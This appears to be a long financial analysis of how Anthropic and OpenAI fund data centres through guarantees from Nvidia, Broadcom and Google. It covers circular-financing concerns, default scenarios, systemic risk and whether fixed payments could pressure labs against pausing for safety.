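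Lenders will therefore have to rely more on the labs' own credit if the programme is to reach that size, and they seem to have begun doing so. Broadcom's support covered 87% of the debt in the June deal, but in the $63 billion October deal it covers losses only up to 72.5% of the outstanding debt. Global Data Center Hub found in the prospectus that Anthropic has itself guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre company's electricity contract.

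Epoch AI expects later deals to become larger and cheaper as the first ones build up a record of payments. But if the programme keeps to its schedule, lenders will have to commit most of the $690 billion by the end of 2028. The first racks began arriving in mid-2026 on five-year leases, so by then lenders will have seen about half of the payments on them and won't know what a five-year-old TPU sells for.

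## Why do chip makers and cloud companies guarantee the labs' payments?

Most of the lenders behind Anthropic's first $50 billion of data centres were protected by a guarantee from Broadcom or Google, and Nvidia has since given a larger one for OpenAI. Suppliers give these guarantees mainly to sell chips. Lenders are wary of a lab with a short credit history, so a supplier with a strong one guarantees the lab's payments. In return, the supplier gets an order, a site where only its chips may run, or shares in the landlord. The guarantee costs the supplier very little as long as the lab pays its rent.

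### Nvidia in Ohio

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's lease at PORTS-Pike, the campus that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. The guarantee covers the land, power and shell for the first 4.25 gigawatts, about half of what OpenAI has leased. According to Nvidia's quarterly report (2026), Nvidia would pay at most $105 billion, and in exchange the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, separately from the guarantee (Avcioglu, 2026).

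Nvidia has given a residual-value guarantee on each lease. If OpenAI defaults by missing payments or becoming insolvent, and SB Energy cannot recover a guaranteed minimum by re-letting or selling the building, Nvidia pays the difference. Nvidia could instead take over the lease, or wait for up to a year while paying some of the site's costs, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*.

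At the rent Anthropic will pay in Kentucky, 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $10 billion a year, or $204 billion over 20 years. Electricity at the Kentucky price would add another $51 billion. Nvidia's maximum guarantee is therefore about 40% of what OpenAI might owe on this part of the campus.

Nvidia doesn't owe any of this yet. SB Energy will build the 4.25 gigawatts in nine phases, and the guarantee on each phase starts only when that phase is ready and its lease begins. The first should be ready in 2028 and the last in 2030. If OpenAI defaulted when two phases were open, Nvidia would owe at most about $23 billion, assuming all nine are equal in size. The guarantee on each phase shrinks over its 20-year lease. Until a phase opens, SB Energy and its lenders bear the risk that it is never finished, as TeraWulf's lenders do at Lake Mariner.

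The guarantee also ends if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) therefore concludes that Nvidia is giving OpenAI a substitute for a credit rating, which seems right. The article also scorns OpenAI's promise to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, because OpenAI would owe the money only after failing to pay its rent. That is a little too harsh, since a company can miss payments and recover, and creditors usually get something back in a bankruptcy, though Nvidia would be unwise to count on being repaid much.

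Nvidia had considered a much larger guarantee. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) relayed a report of talks about $250 billion for the whole campus. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day's trading, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the reduction from that amount to the final figure comes from covering only about half the site. On the July terms, 4.25 of the campus's 8 gigawatts would have come to about $133 billion. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts. If it did so on the same terms as the final deal, its maximum guarantee would rise to about $199 billion.

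Nvidia could pay the guarantee's current maximum with less than nine months of cash from its operations at the early 2026 rate. It expects each generation of chips at the site to bring in $150–200 billion of revenue. In the quarter that ended in July, it kept 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products. At that margin, one generation would leave it with $112–150 billion, enough to cover the whole guarantee if OpenAI paid for the chips before defaulting.

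This overstates what Nvidia gains, because during a shortage it could sell the chips to someone else without a guarantee. The guarantee is more valuable to Nvidia later, when chips may be easier to get and OpenAI will be filling the same buildings with second and third generations of chips. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* notes that the deal shuts AMD and Broadcom out of the largest campus in OpenAI's pipeline.

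### Broadcom's share of a loss

Broadcom competes with Nvidia for the labs' orders, and analysts think this is why it offers guarantees too. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research said Broadcom was "having to follow suit", according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, gave a different reason in September, saying the company was helping two leading labs bridge the gap between their present cash flow and their upfront investments, as SiliconANGLE reported. Both explanations can be true, because the labs need the credit and will probably buy more from whichever supplier provides it.

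Broadcom's largest guarantee so far is part of the $63 billion deal of October 2026, which pays for equipment that Anthropic will lease from 2027. According to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026), Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging about $43.5 billion of senior loans, and Blackstone has committed to provide junior debt.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the price the equipment sells for. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $25 billion, Broadcom would owe $18.5 billion. The lenders would then recover $43.5 billion, or 72.5% of the outstanding amount, and be $16.5 billion short.

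The junior lenders bear the loss. The senior loans are about $43.5 billion, so Broadcom's promise appears to cover them exactly. It also suggests that the debt will be about $60 billion at its peak, with the other $3 billion perhaps coming from the SPV's owners. The table assumes that split, and that the senior lenders are paid first from the proceeds.

| Equipment sells for, $ billion | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
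|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 43.5 | 0 | 0 | 16.5 |
| 25 | 18.5 | 0 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 0 | 16.5 |

The junior lenders bear the first $16.5 billion of any loss, and Broadcom bears the rest, which could be as much as about $43 billion. That is on top of a maximum of $29 billion for the June deal. Broadcom is supporting a smaller share of the debt than in the June deal, but the total debt is much larger.

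Even with the guarantee, the banks needed persuading. ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд* relays a report that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent nearly two months persuading them. Some banks grew uneasy towards the end and agreed only after getting higher interest rates and further assurances about the guarantee. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom very strong, but has warned that several such deals in a short time would make the company riskier.

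### Paying the rent with notes

Broadcom will accept $42 billion of notes in place of chip rent, which could cover about a third of a five-year TPU lease worth $125.2 billion. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with a note and left it outstanding for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion at the normal rate of 9%. Rijo found in the contracts that the rate is 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is missing its revenue conditions, which would raise the amount owed to $1.47 billion.

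If Anthropic does not meet the conditions, the notes may also convert into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News. A $1 billion note would then become shares worth about $1.18 billion. Broadcom would gain at the expense of Anthropic's other shareholders, who would already be disappointed with the business.

The notes would help Anthropic through a temporary shortage of cash, but might not help in a crisis. Anthropic has warned that some kinds of default could make much of its lease due at once and limit its use of the notes. It has already had to put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. For now it has little reason to use the notes, because on 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit. It did not expect to sell any notes before its flotation.

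### Google backs the buildings

Google mostly guarantees payments for buildings. According to El Cronista's *La apuesta secreta de Google por Anthropic*, a Google executive told the Financial Times that each company was using its balance sheet, Google to back the data centres and Broadcom to back the chips. Google started with the five sites in Anthropic's first programme. By July 2026 it had backed ten projects with a combined 2.4 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*.

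If every tenant defaulted, Google would owe up to $43.8 billion, compared with $6.5 billion nine months earlier. Barchart's *Google Piles On Off-Balance-Sheet Risk to Fuel Its AI Chip Push* reports a further $24.1 billion of guarantees awaiting final terms and $7.6 billion connected with power. Google's parent, Alphabet, has recorded a liability of only $815 million for the lease guarantees, under 2% of the maximum. Most of the guarantees were not yet in force. Shah (2026) cites a report that the sites were unfinished and that Google's executives expected TPU revenue to exceed what the guarantees could cost.

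Google also receives shares in some of the companies it helps. Its rights to buy shares could give it about 14% of TeraWulf and 5.4% of Cipher. In July it was expected to get around 20% of a project in Hubbard, Texas, where the developer Nexus was seeking $15 billion for a campus and gas plant that Anthropic would use. Google had agreed to guarantee Anthropic's rent and power payments there, but only up to the minimum lenders required, according to CNA's *Banks in talks to lend $15 billion for Anthropic data center*.

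Google also has less reason to worry about a default because it could use the buildings itself. At Lake Mariner, it can take over the lease if Fluidstack fails. A half-empty building with a large power connection would be far more useful to Google than to an insurance company, because Google runs TPUs itself and was short of computing power in 2026. It agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity from October 2026 to June 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic*.

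Anthropic still needs this help when it leases a site directly. On 4 November TeraWulf announced that Google would back the financing of the Kentucky site too, as CNA's *TeraWulf gets credit backstop from Google for Anthropic data-center project* reported. Google is rated AA+ and Aa2, close to the top of the scale, so lenders will accept a lower interest rate. Nscale was also looking for a guarantor, possibly Nvidia, for a site it is building for Anthropic, according to ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic*.

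### Is this circular financing?

Critics call these deals circular, arguing that a supplier supports a customer so that the customer can buy from it. Investors can infer less about demand from the resulting sales, because the buyer might not have bought, or might not have been able to borrow, without the seller's help. The seller also keeps some of the risk that it would normally pass on in a sale.

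Nvidia is guaranteeing OpenAI's lease in Ohio, but says "OpenAI will pay the lease." It compares the guarantee to reserving memory chips from its suppliers, because land and power are now scarce too. If OpenAI leaves, Nvidia expects to find another tenant because so many companies use its chips.

The reply is correct about the cash, since Nvidia pays nothing unless OpenAI defaults, and any payment would go to SB Energy for the building, not back to Nvidia for chips. But the deal is still circular by the critics' definition, which depends on whose credit makes the lease possible. Nvidia itself writes that labs like OpenAI can't finance such sites on their own, and it is providing its credit in exchange for exclusive supply.

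That doesn't make it unsound. A car maker that lends to its buyers also helps customers buy from it, and this is generally accepted when the buyers have steady jobs. Boeing and GE developed a similar model to sell aircraft and engines. The arrangements between AI companies also differ in when the supplier has to use its own money. AMD, for instance, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

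| Arrangement | What the supplier provides | What it gets | When it uses its own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia in Ohio | Guarantee of up to $105 billion | Exclusive supply | If OpenAI defaults |
| Nvidia and neoclouds | Promise to buy $36 billion of cloud services | Chip sales to the neoclouds | Unless they find other customers or it no longer has to buy |
| Broadcom's October deal | Guarantee of up to about $43 billion | Equipment sales | If Anthropic defaults |
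| Broadcom's notes | Up to $42 billion of credit | Interest or shares, and a customer for its racks | When Anthropic pays rent with notes |
| Google's leases | Guarantees of up to $43.8 billion | TPU sales and shares in landlords | If a tenant defaults |
| AMD and Anthropic | Investment of up to $5 billion | Orders for up to 2 GW | When it invests |

The arrangement in the second row has attracted less attention than the one in Ohio, but it is closer to what critics have in mind. The neoclouds buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia promises to rent computing power from them. The neoclouds can sell that computing power to others at a better price, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. If no one else wants it, Nvidia has to pay to use chips it has just sold.

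### When the sales would be unsound

Fortune sees Ohio as a test of whether AI companies can earn enough from outside the industry to justify the spending the industry is financing itself. Anthropic is doing well so far, because its revenue more than covers its computing bill. OpenAI is doing less well. Its operating loss in early 2026 exceeded its revenue, so investors were covering much of its spending. If the labs' suppliers became the main source of that money, chip sales would largely reflect how much the suppliers were willing to lend.

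A supplier may also profit from a sale that nobody should have financed. Suppose a chip maker sells $10 billion of chips that cost it $2.5 billion to make. Lenders finance the whole purchase, and the chip maker guarantees $6 billion of their money. If the customer fails at once and the chips become worthless, the chip maker pays the $6 billion and is still $1.5 billion ahead, while the lenders lose $4 billion. With margins like Nvidia's, a supplier can afford to back customers that a careful bank would refuse. Broadcom is probably less able to do this with TPUs, because it buys the hardware from Google before reselling it.

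For this reason, the lenders without a guarantee are the best check on these deals. They can rely only on the lab's rent and the second-hand value of the chips, and they gain nothing from chip sales. They took on a larger share of Broadcom's October deal than of the June one, which is mildly reassuring. Suppliers having to guarantee nearly all the debt to get an order financed would be a bad sign.

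Nvidia could end up taking on more risk in Ohio. Its guarantee there covers only the buildings, so OpenAI or someone else still has to pay for $150–200 billion of chips. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, mentions separate talks in which Nvidia might help to finance up to $350 billion of chip purchases. If Nvidia guaranteed payment for both the buildings and the chips, OpenAI and the lenders would have little money to lose before Nvidia began losing its own, and the chip sale would be weak evidence that anyone else believed in the project.

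Nvidia's argument that it could find another tenant if OpenAI failed depends on the reason for the failure. If OpenAI had lost its customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more computing power and might want the site. But if people were spending less on AI in general, Nvidia would have to find a tenant for a multi-gigawatt site in rural Ohio while its own chip sales were falling. State of AI adds that no campus of this size has ever come up for re-letting, so nobody knows how much rent it would bring in.

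Anthropic's use of the Broadcom notes may be an earlier sign of trouble than a default. If Anthropic started paying rent with the notes while it still had plenty of cash, it might be doing so just for convenience, although 9% is an expensive rate. If it did so because it had run out of cash, Broadcom would be lending Anthropic the money to rent Broadcom's own equipment.

### From cloud companies to chip suppliers?

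The labs now rely more on chip suppliers, but they still rely on cloud companies too. In 2025 OpenAI needed Oracle's credit to get its buildings. For the first half of the Ohio campus it needs Nvidia's credit, and it has given up the option of using other chips there. Oracle is still building the four campuses that will supply most of the computing power OpenAI gets next.

In Anthropic's case, chip makers and cloud companies overlap. Google is one of its biggest cloud suppliers, designs the TPUs and guarantees the payments on many of the buildings that will hold them. By leasing sites directly, Anthropic can avoid having Google run its machines, but it has become more dependent on Google's credit. It also depends on Broadcom for chips, guarantees and potentially loans. Anthropic told investors that these roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing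 power.

OpenAI cannot easily avoid relying on the same companies by designing its own chip, because it needs Broadcom to turn the design into a product. Broadcom does the same work for Google's TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware, so two of the largest American labs depend on Broadcom.

A chip supplier that guarantees a lab's payments can influence which sites get financed and, as in Ohio, which chips go into them, whereas a cloud company's power over a lab comes from being able to keep scarce machines for itself. Anthropic is better protected from a guarantor's influence than OpenAI, because it has several suppliers competing to support it, a great deal of cash and no comparable exclusive deal.

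The labs could do without most of this support if they had good credit ratings. SpaceX obtained investment-grade ratings from all three main agencies soon after it went public, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). An investor quoted there expects the agencies to look at Anthropic's future commitments, short history and "circular counterparty relationships". The deals that labs use to compensate for not having a rating may therefore make a good rating harder to get. The guarantee of OpenAI's payments in Ohio will end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory rating, though the data centres there will still use Nvidia's chips.

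## What happens if the labs cannot use or pay for what they have ordered?

Guarantees determine who loses money if a lab stops paying, but they do not make the lab more able to pay. That depends on whether it earns enough revenue in time. Labs have to order capacity long before they know how much they can sell, and their payments run for years even though their customers can leave at short notice. Their buildings also outlast several sets of chips.

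### Income that can vanish and bills that can't

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Five customers account for about a quarter of revenue, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes. If all five halved their use, Anthropic would lose about $8.5 billion in annual revenue, based on its third-quarter pace, but would still owe Google and Amazon the same minimum payments.

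Anthropic is trying to fix this by offering lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. Kahn reports that by June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is less than a sixth of the $69.8 billion it has to pay its suppliers in the year starting 30 September.

Customers also have alternatives. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the Chinese firm Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan argues that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. That may well be true of the industry, but it wouldn't help a lab whose customers had moved to a cheaper rival.

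Buildings also outlast chips. Over its 20-year lease in Kentucky, Anthropic would need four sets of chips if it leased each for five years. At TeraWulf's estimate, the four sets would cost about $40 billion, twice the rent. TeraWulf will deliver the site in 2027 and 2028, according to capefearadvisors, so Anthropic will have to persuade somebody to finance a second set in about 2032, even if lenders have become wary of AI by then.

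Labs also have to order computing power early, which means forecasting four to six quarters ahead. Anthropic bought the capacity it is using now 12 to 18 months in advance, and buildings can take longer. Even a forecast for the next quarter can be far off. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. A forecast made in June that assumed the second-quarter growth rate would continue would have put third-quarter revenue at $28 billion, but Anthropic took in $17 billion.

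So far Anthropic's mistake has been to order too little capacity, which is also expensive. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, interviewed by Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, points out that a lab whose sites open late must turn customers away or buy scarcer capacity elsewhere. But ordering too much is more dangerous, because it can bankrupt a lab rather than just slow its growth.

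### What if the revenue comes a year late?

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals cost $103 billion a year. That is more than twice the company's revenue at its second-quarter pace of about $46 billion a year. At the third-quarter pace of $68 billion, revenue would still fall a third short.

Anthropic would need about $187 billion in annual revenue to cover a $103 billion computing bill, if its other costs stay at the same share of revenue as in the third quarter. Those costs were about $7.6 billion that quarter, or 45% of revenue, which left 55% for computing. Revenue of $187 billion would be four times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter and 2.8 times that in the third.

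Most of the five deals should be billing at close to their full rate by early 2028. To reach $187 billion a year by then, Anthropic's revenue has to grow by about 18% a quarter, or roughly double each year. That would be extraordinary for almost any other company of this size, but it would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, whose revenue grew more than twice as fast in the third quarter, which thezvi described as "not good growth".

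The table shows what happens if revenue falls short. If revenue growth runs a year late, 2028 revenue is half what was planned. The fourth column assumes Anthropic still has the $213 billion it expected to hold after selling shares in November 2026. The last column removes the SpaceX contract, which costs about $37 billion a year.

| Revenue in 2028, $ billion | Other costs, at 45% | Shortfall with all five deals | How long $213 billion would last | Shortfall without SpaceX |
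|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (on time) | 84 | None | – | None |
| 94 (a year late) | 42 | 51 | About 4 years | 14 |
| 68 (no growth since the third quarter of 2026) | 31 | 66 | About 3 years | 29 |
| 46 (back to the second-quarter pace) | 21 | 78 | Under 3 years | 41 |

A year's delay would therefore use up about a quarter of Anthropic's cash. That would be painful, but the company would survive, especially if it ended its contract with SpaceX. The contract looked expensive when Anthropic signed it, but part of the high price is for the right to stop paying.

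These figures are rough and leave out some large costs. Nscale, Lambda and the leased buildings could add another $25 billion a year. The table also assumes that other costs fall with revenue. If Anthropic had already hired staff and bought advertising for a $187 billion business, a year's delay would cost $93 billion instead of $51 billion. But some of those costs are probably shares given to employees, which use no cash.

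Apart from its SpaceX deal, Anthropic can mostly end its contracts early only if the supplier fails to meet its obligations, so it has to keep paying even if its own sales disappoint. According to Tom's Hardware, it can leave its Microsoft contract only if Microsoft seriously breaches it or fails to deliver. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal, but only if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on the building in time. The Broadcom leases end early only if there is a default.

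If a lab left SpaceX, SpaceX would lose the lab's business but still have to repay its own lenders. These include the lenders behind a $32 billion debt deal that it arranged in November 2026 to pay for access to chips, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

### Following a default

If Anthropic's revenue stalls and it runs short of cash in 2029, it might first pay some of its chip rent with notes to Broadcom, which would delay the lenders' losses.

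If a lab stopped paying altogether, the SPVs that own the chips would have no income. The SPVs' owners and junior lenders would take the first losses, followed by Broadcom.

A landlord without a guarantee from Google would still owe its own lenders and would have to look for another tenant. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would be left with machines that Anthropic had promised to use, and would have to claim the minimum payments it still owed them alongside its other creditors.

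Google would have to honour its guarantees and would, at the same time, lose a cloud customer that had promised it more than $121 billion. Its $23 billion investment in Anthropic would also be worth much less. Broadcom could owe up to $72 billion under its two largest guarantees while its orders were falling away. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund calls this kind of combination a "triple whammy", in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives.

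A guarantee is most useful when the guarantor's finances are unrelated to the borrower's, but Google and Broadcom are in the same business as the companies they are guaranteeing. According to UA.News, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School told Fortune that suppliers' guarantees may reduce the risk for each lender while concentrating it in the financial system as a whole.

### Private credit, insurers and the central banks

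The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the financing of AI was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one area more likely to spread. The Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of debt that year, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. It also said that problems at one company can make it harder for similar projects to borrow, Business Standard reported. A default by Anthropic could therefore raise OpenAI's cost of borrowing even if OpenAI's business were fine.

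The IMF grew more worried during 2026. In April it said the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it listed a fall in AI-related asset prices as one of three main threats to the financial system. Radio Generation's *IMF warns AI investment correction, debt and cyberattacks could destabilise markets* (2026) reports that the IMF had examined 14 circular deals made since 2023, involving about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt and linked to $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If the companies that promised this revenue can't provide it, the shares lose value and the debt becomes harder to repay.

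Losses could spread through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* reports that Morgan Stanley expects private credit to finance around $700 billion of data-centre spending between 2026 and 2028. Some of these funds let investors withdraw money every few months, but their loans last for years. If too many investors withdraw at once, the fund has to sell loans at a discount or make investors wait. Apollo, Blackstone and Blue Owl, which have all financed data centres for the labs or for Meta, had each limited withdrawals from private-credit funds by spring 2026, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*.

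That turbulence came from worries about company loans in general, not about data centres. It still matters to the labs, because a fund struggling to repay its investors has less to lend for new data centres. The IMF judged in April that any wider damage would probably be contained, since only some private-credit funds let investors withdraw early.

Insurers are better protected because they can usually hold a loan until it is repaid, and the debt they bought in Broadcom's June deal is supported by Broadcom. But they therefore rely on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's. If a rating agency downgraded Broadcom for backing too many deals, as Moody's has warned could happen, insurers might have to hold more capital against all the debt Broadcom supports, even if every lab were still paying its rent.

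*IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that the IMF has proposed limits on borrowing in the AI sector and in private credit, and tougher capital rules for banks with concentrated exposures. Markets have coped so far. When AI shares fell sharply in July 2026, some investors who had borrowed to buy them had to sell, but trading stayed orderly. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* adds that major share indices had fallen by about 4–6% in the three months to late November with little effect on other markets. This is only mildly reassuring, because the large labs were still paying their bills throughout, and nobody has yet seen how lenders would react if one stopped.

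### Would the government rescue a lab?

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could help OpenAI finance its chips. The reaction was hostile, and she soon denied that the company was seeking a bailout. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other labs would replace any that failed.

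Critics were not convinced. Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026), an opinion column, cites a letter in which OpenAI had urged the White House to support America's AI industry with "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees". OpenAI could fairly reply that helping factories and power plants is different from rescuing a lab, but a loan guarantee still puts public money at risk. If a government guarantee cut the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 8.5% to 5%, the borrower would save $350 million a year, but taxpayers would cover the loss if the borrower failed, much as they would in a bailout.

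By mid-2026 the argument had moved on to public ownership. OpenAI and other companies reportedly proposed putting some of their shares into a fund for the public. The column objects that the government would then justify every later subsidy as protecting the public's stake. But shareholders don't have to put in more money when a company struggles, and the public would lose no money if shares it got for free became worthless. The objection is more reasonable as a political worry, since voters who own part of OpenAI might want the government to save it.

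The government controls the power for OpenAI's Ohio campus, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was helping to decide who would get it, according to Mint's *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing*. If OpenAI failed, officials would be left with new power plants without their main customer. They would have a reason to help someone keep the campus running, but it could be another company, such as Google or Microsoft, and OpenAI's shareholders could still lose everything.

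Lenders don't seem to expect a government rescue. If they thought the Treasury would repay them, they would accept interest rates much lower than the 8.5% on Anthropic's unsupported chip debt or the high teens on SB Energy's building for OpenAI.

### Why it may not come to that

Anthropic is currently far from default. It still has most of the money it has raised, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi. It keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running Claude for paying customers. OpenAI has less protection because its operating losses have been much larger. But most of its rent in Ohio won't begin until 2028 or later.

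If a data centre opened late, Anthropic could make up some of the shortfall by moving machines from research to serving customers. This would do little if customers were leaving, because Anthropic would have no customers for the extra machines and would still owe the same amount for them.

Landlords could re-let many of the sites if a lab gave them up, but the chips inside might bring in very little. Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, compares AI chips to airlines because they cost little to run once bought. "The moment you have overcapacity, pricing goes into freefall," he said, as Mint reported. An owner with idle chips will accept almost any rent above the cost of electricity, and that may be far too little to repay the lenders.

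Staged lending also limits the damage, but it protects lenders more than labs. If lenders stopped after half the racks for a building had arrived, Anthropic would have half the computing power it planned for and still owe rent on the whole building.

Together, these points make a default by Anthropic before 2028 look unlikely. After that, the risk depends mostly on how much its revenue grows in 2027, which neither the company nor its lenders can know yet.

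### Do fixed payments make it harder to slow down?

Large fixed payments could make it harder for a lab to delay a model when safety tests find something worrying, or to pause training until it understands the model better. The lab needs new models to bring in revenue, and the people deciding whether a model is safe enough know that the lab will owe its suppliers the same amount even if they delay it.

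Anthropic's own statements support much of this argument. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. The company told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that slower growth could make a default more likely. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also describes the decision about whether a model is safe enough to release as a judgement call. Financial pressure can influence a judgement call more easily than a test with a clear pass mark.

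Fixed payments may add less to the cost of delaying a single release than it seems, though. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of Anthropic's revenue came with about 15 cents of serving costs and 19 cents of partner fees and marketing. A delay that lost the company a dollar of sales would leave it 66 cents worse off if it could stop paying for the unused machines, and 81 cents worse off if it could not. Fixed payments therefore make a delay about a quarter more expensive.

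How much a lab saves by pausing training depends on whether it can hand back the machines. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If two-thirds of that went on training, research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, Anthropic could save about $6.6 billion by stopping all that work for three months and handing back the machines. Under take-or-pay contracts it would save nothing, and a lab that pays for idle machines will be under pressure to use them.

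That pressure also depends on the lab's cash, and would be greatest if the lab were already in financial difficulty. With more than $200 billion in the bank, Anthropic can afford to hold a model back for a few months. If its revenue were already a year late and it was losing $51 billion a year, the same delay might frighten its lenders.

A lab that cannot use or pay for everything it has ordered could respond in several ways, such as putting off further chip purchases. Anthropic's looser arrangements for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031 may leave some room for this. But the Broadcom leases Anthropic has already signed are fixed, and a lab that discovers a problem can't cancel chips it ordered months earlier.

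A lab could also rent out machines it isn't using, as SpaceX did, but the most likely tenants are other labs. If Anthropic paused training because it thought the next generation of models was dangerous, and rented its machines to a competitor that kept going, the rent would help pay its bills, but the competitor would develop those models faster. If all the labs paused together, there would be too few tenants for the machines.

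The best objection is that a lab that paused training could still use its machines for safety research, or to run existing models for customers. While customers are waiting for capacity, running those models would bring in revenue, so a pause might even pay for itself until a rival released a better model.

The record so far gives some support to each side. In September 2026, when Anthropic was signing some of its largest contracts, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. In November the company limited Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes, and so gave up some sales. But on the same day it released Claude Fable 5.2, a variant of the same underlying model. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not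 slow down unless the rest of the industry does. None of this proves that the payments were the deciding factor, because a lab with no debts would also worry about falling behind its rivals.

Large payments also give a lab a reason to be careful. Anthropic warns that a serious safety incident at any lab could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that owes more than $100 billion a year couldn't pay if it lost its customers that way. But a lab that is short of money may care more about avoiding a delay, which is certain to cost it money immediately, than about preventing an incident that may never happen.

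Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could refuse if other shareholders demanded an early release. Suppliers' contracts are less flexible, and none of the ways out of them that Tom's Hardware lists covers a pause for safety reasons.

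## Does the shift spread control of computing power or concentrate it?

Direct leasing should lower the share of AI chips that Amazon, Google and the other hyperscalers own, but it also helps OpenAI and Anthropic use a larger share. Whether control is spreading therefore depends on whether control means owning the chips, using them, or being able to decide what runs on them and cut off access.

### Who owns the chips

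Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That leaves nearly a quarter for everyone else, including SpaceX, the neoclouds and many smaller owners.

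These figures are estimates, because there is no public register of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from chip makers' sales and divides them among buyers, using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. The count leaves out chips smuggled into China. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from April 2026, put the five hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The exact level is therefore uncertain by several points, but both estimates show a rise.

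The totals are in H100-equivalents, which compare chips only by their peak speed at simple (8-bit) calculations. The actual difference in speed between two chips depends on the job, because memory, networking and software also affect it.

Direct leases make ownership harder to count. Epoch AI has so far counted every TPU as Google's, but AI XPV Platform owns the ones it leases to Anthropic. Correcting this won't change the totals much. The first chip lease covers about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. If the total keeps tripling every year, it will reach 180 million by the end of 2027, and the leased TPUs will be less than 1% of it. All the capacity Anthropic is leasing through Broadcom, about 4.7 gigawatts, would be under 4%.

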